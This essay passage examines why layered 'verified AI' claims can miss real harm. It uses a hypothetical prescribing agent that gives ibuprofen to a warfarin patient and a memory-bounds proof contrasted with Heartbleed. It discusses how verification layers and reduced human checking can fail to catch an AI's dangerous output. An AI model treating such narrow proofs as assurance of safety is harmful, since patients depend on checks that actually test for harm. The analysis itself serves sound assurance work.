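Suppose a company offers a hospital "trusted, verified AI prescribing" with four layers of protection. A patient with back pain takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The AI agent overlooks this and prescribes an ordinary dose of ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin.

| Layer | What it verifies | What it adds | What happens in this case |
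|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic inference | The same input always gives the same output | Investigators can replay the decision | The replay recommends ibuprofen again |
| Proof of inference | The output came from the declared model | The company can't secretly use a cheaper model | The proof is valid |
| Ledger | Nobody has altered the record unnoticed | Staff can't quietly rewrite it after an accident | The record of the prescription is accurate |
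| Proved dosing rule | The program never prints a dose above the table's limit | Doses above the limit can't get through | The dose is within the limit |

The prescription passes through all four layers, even though each one works as designed and all their technical assumptions hold. The hospital wants to know that the medicine won't harm the patient. The closest property that has been verified is the dosing rule. Following that rule would protect this patient only if every dose within the table's limit were safe alongside the patient's other medicines. Nobody has shown this, and in fact some doses within the limit are unsafe with those medicines.

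Four layers can sound much safer than one. If four independent checks each missed 10% of dangerous prescriptions, only 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, would get past them all. But the first three layers don't check whether a prescription is dangerous, so each of them misses 100%. If the dosing rule misses 10%, the share that gets past all four is

1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 10%.

The company could add a rule that blocks dangerous combinations of drugs, using a list drawn up by pharmacists. The hospital would still have to ensure that the agent had a complete record of each patient's medicines. If pharmacists then reviewed 600 randomly chosen prescriptions and found none dangerous, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of all prescriptions were dangerous. This would be evidence about patients, which none of the original layers provided.

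Calling a system "verified" could do harm by making people check its output less carefully. Suppose the old system produced ten dangerous prescriptions a month and nurses caught eight. Its verified replacement produces only five, but the nurses trust it more and catch only two. Three dangerous prescriptions a month would then reach patients, up from two.

### A claim that passes

Now suppose that a company claims to have proved that a program never reads outside its own memory. If that memory starts at address b and contains n bytes, the proof shows that every address a from which the program reads satisfies

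b ≤ a < b + n.

Suppose a proof shows that a program reads only a certain range of memory addresses. Whether this holds when the program runs depends on the processor and operating system working as the proof assumes. A customer who runs several programs on one computer may want assurance that this one can't read the others' data. The bridging premise, which connects the proof to that assurance, is that the other programs keep their data outside the range. An engineer can check this in the operating system. The claim passes the test because both properties are about memory addresses, and nobody has to judge what counts as harm.

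It would fail if the company advertised that the program "can't leak passwords". In 2014, researchers found a bug called Heartbleed in software that many websites used for HTTPS. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was much longer and ask the server to repeat it. The server would send back up to 64 kilobytes of neighbouring data from the program's own memory, sometimes including passwords. To rule this out, the company would have to prove that the program never reads past the end of the message it is repeating.
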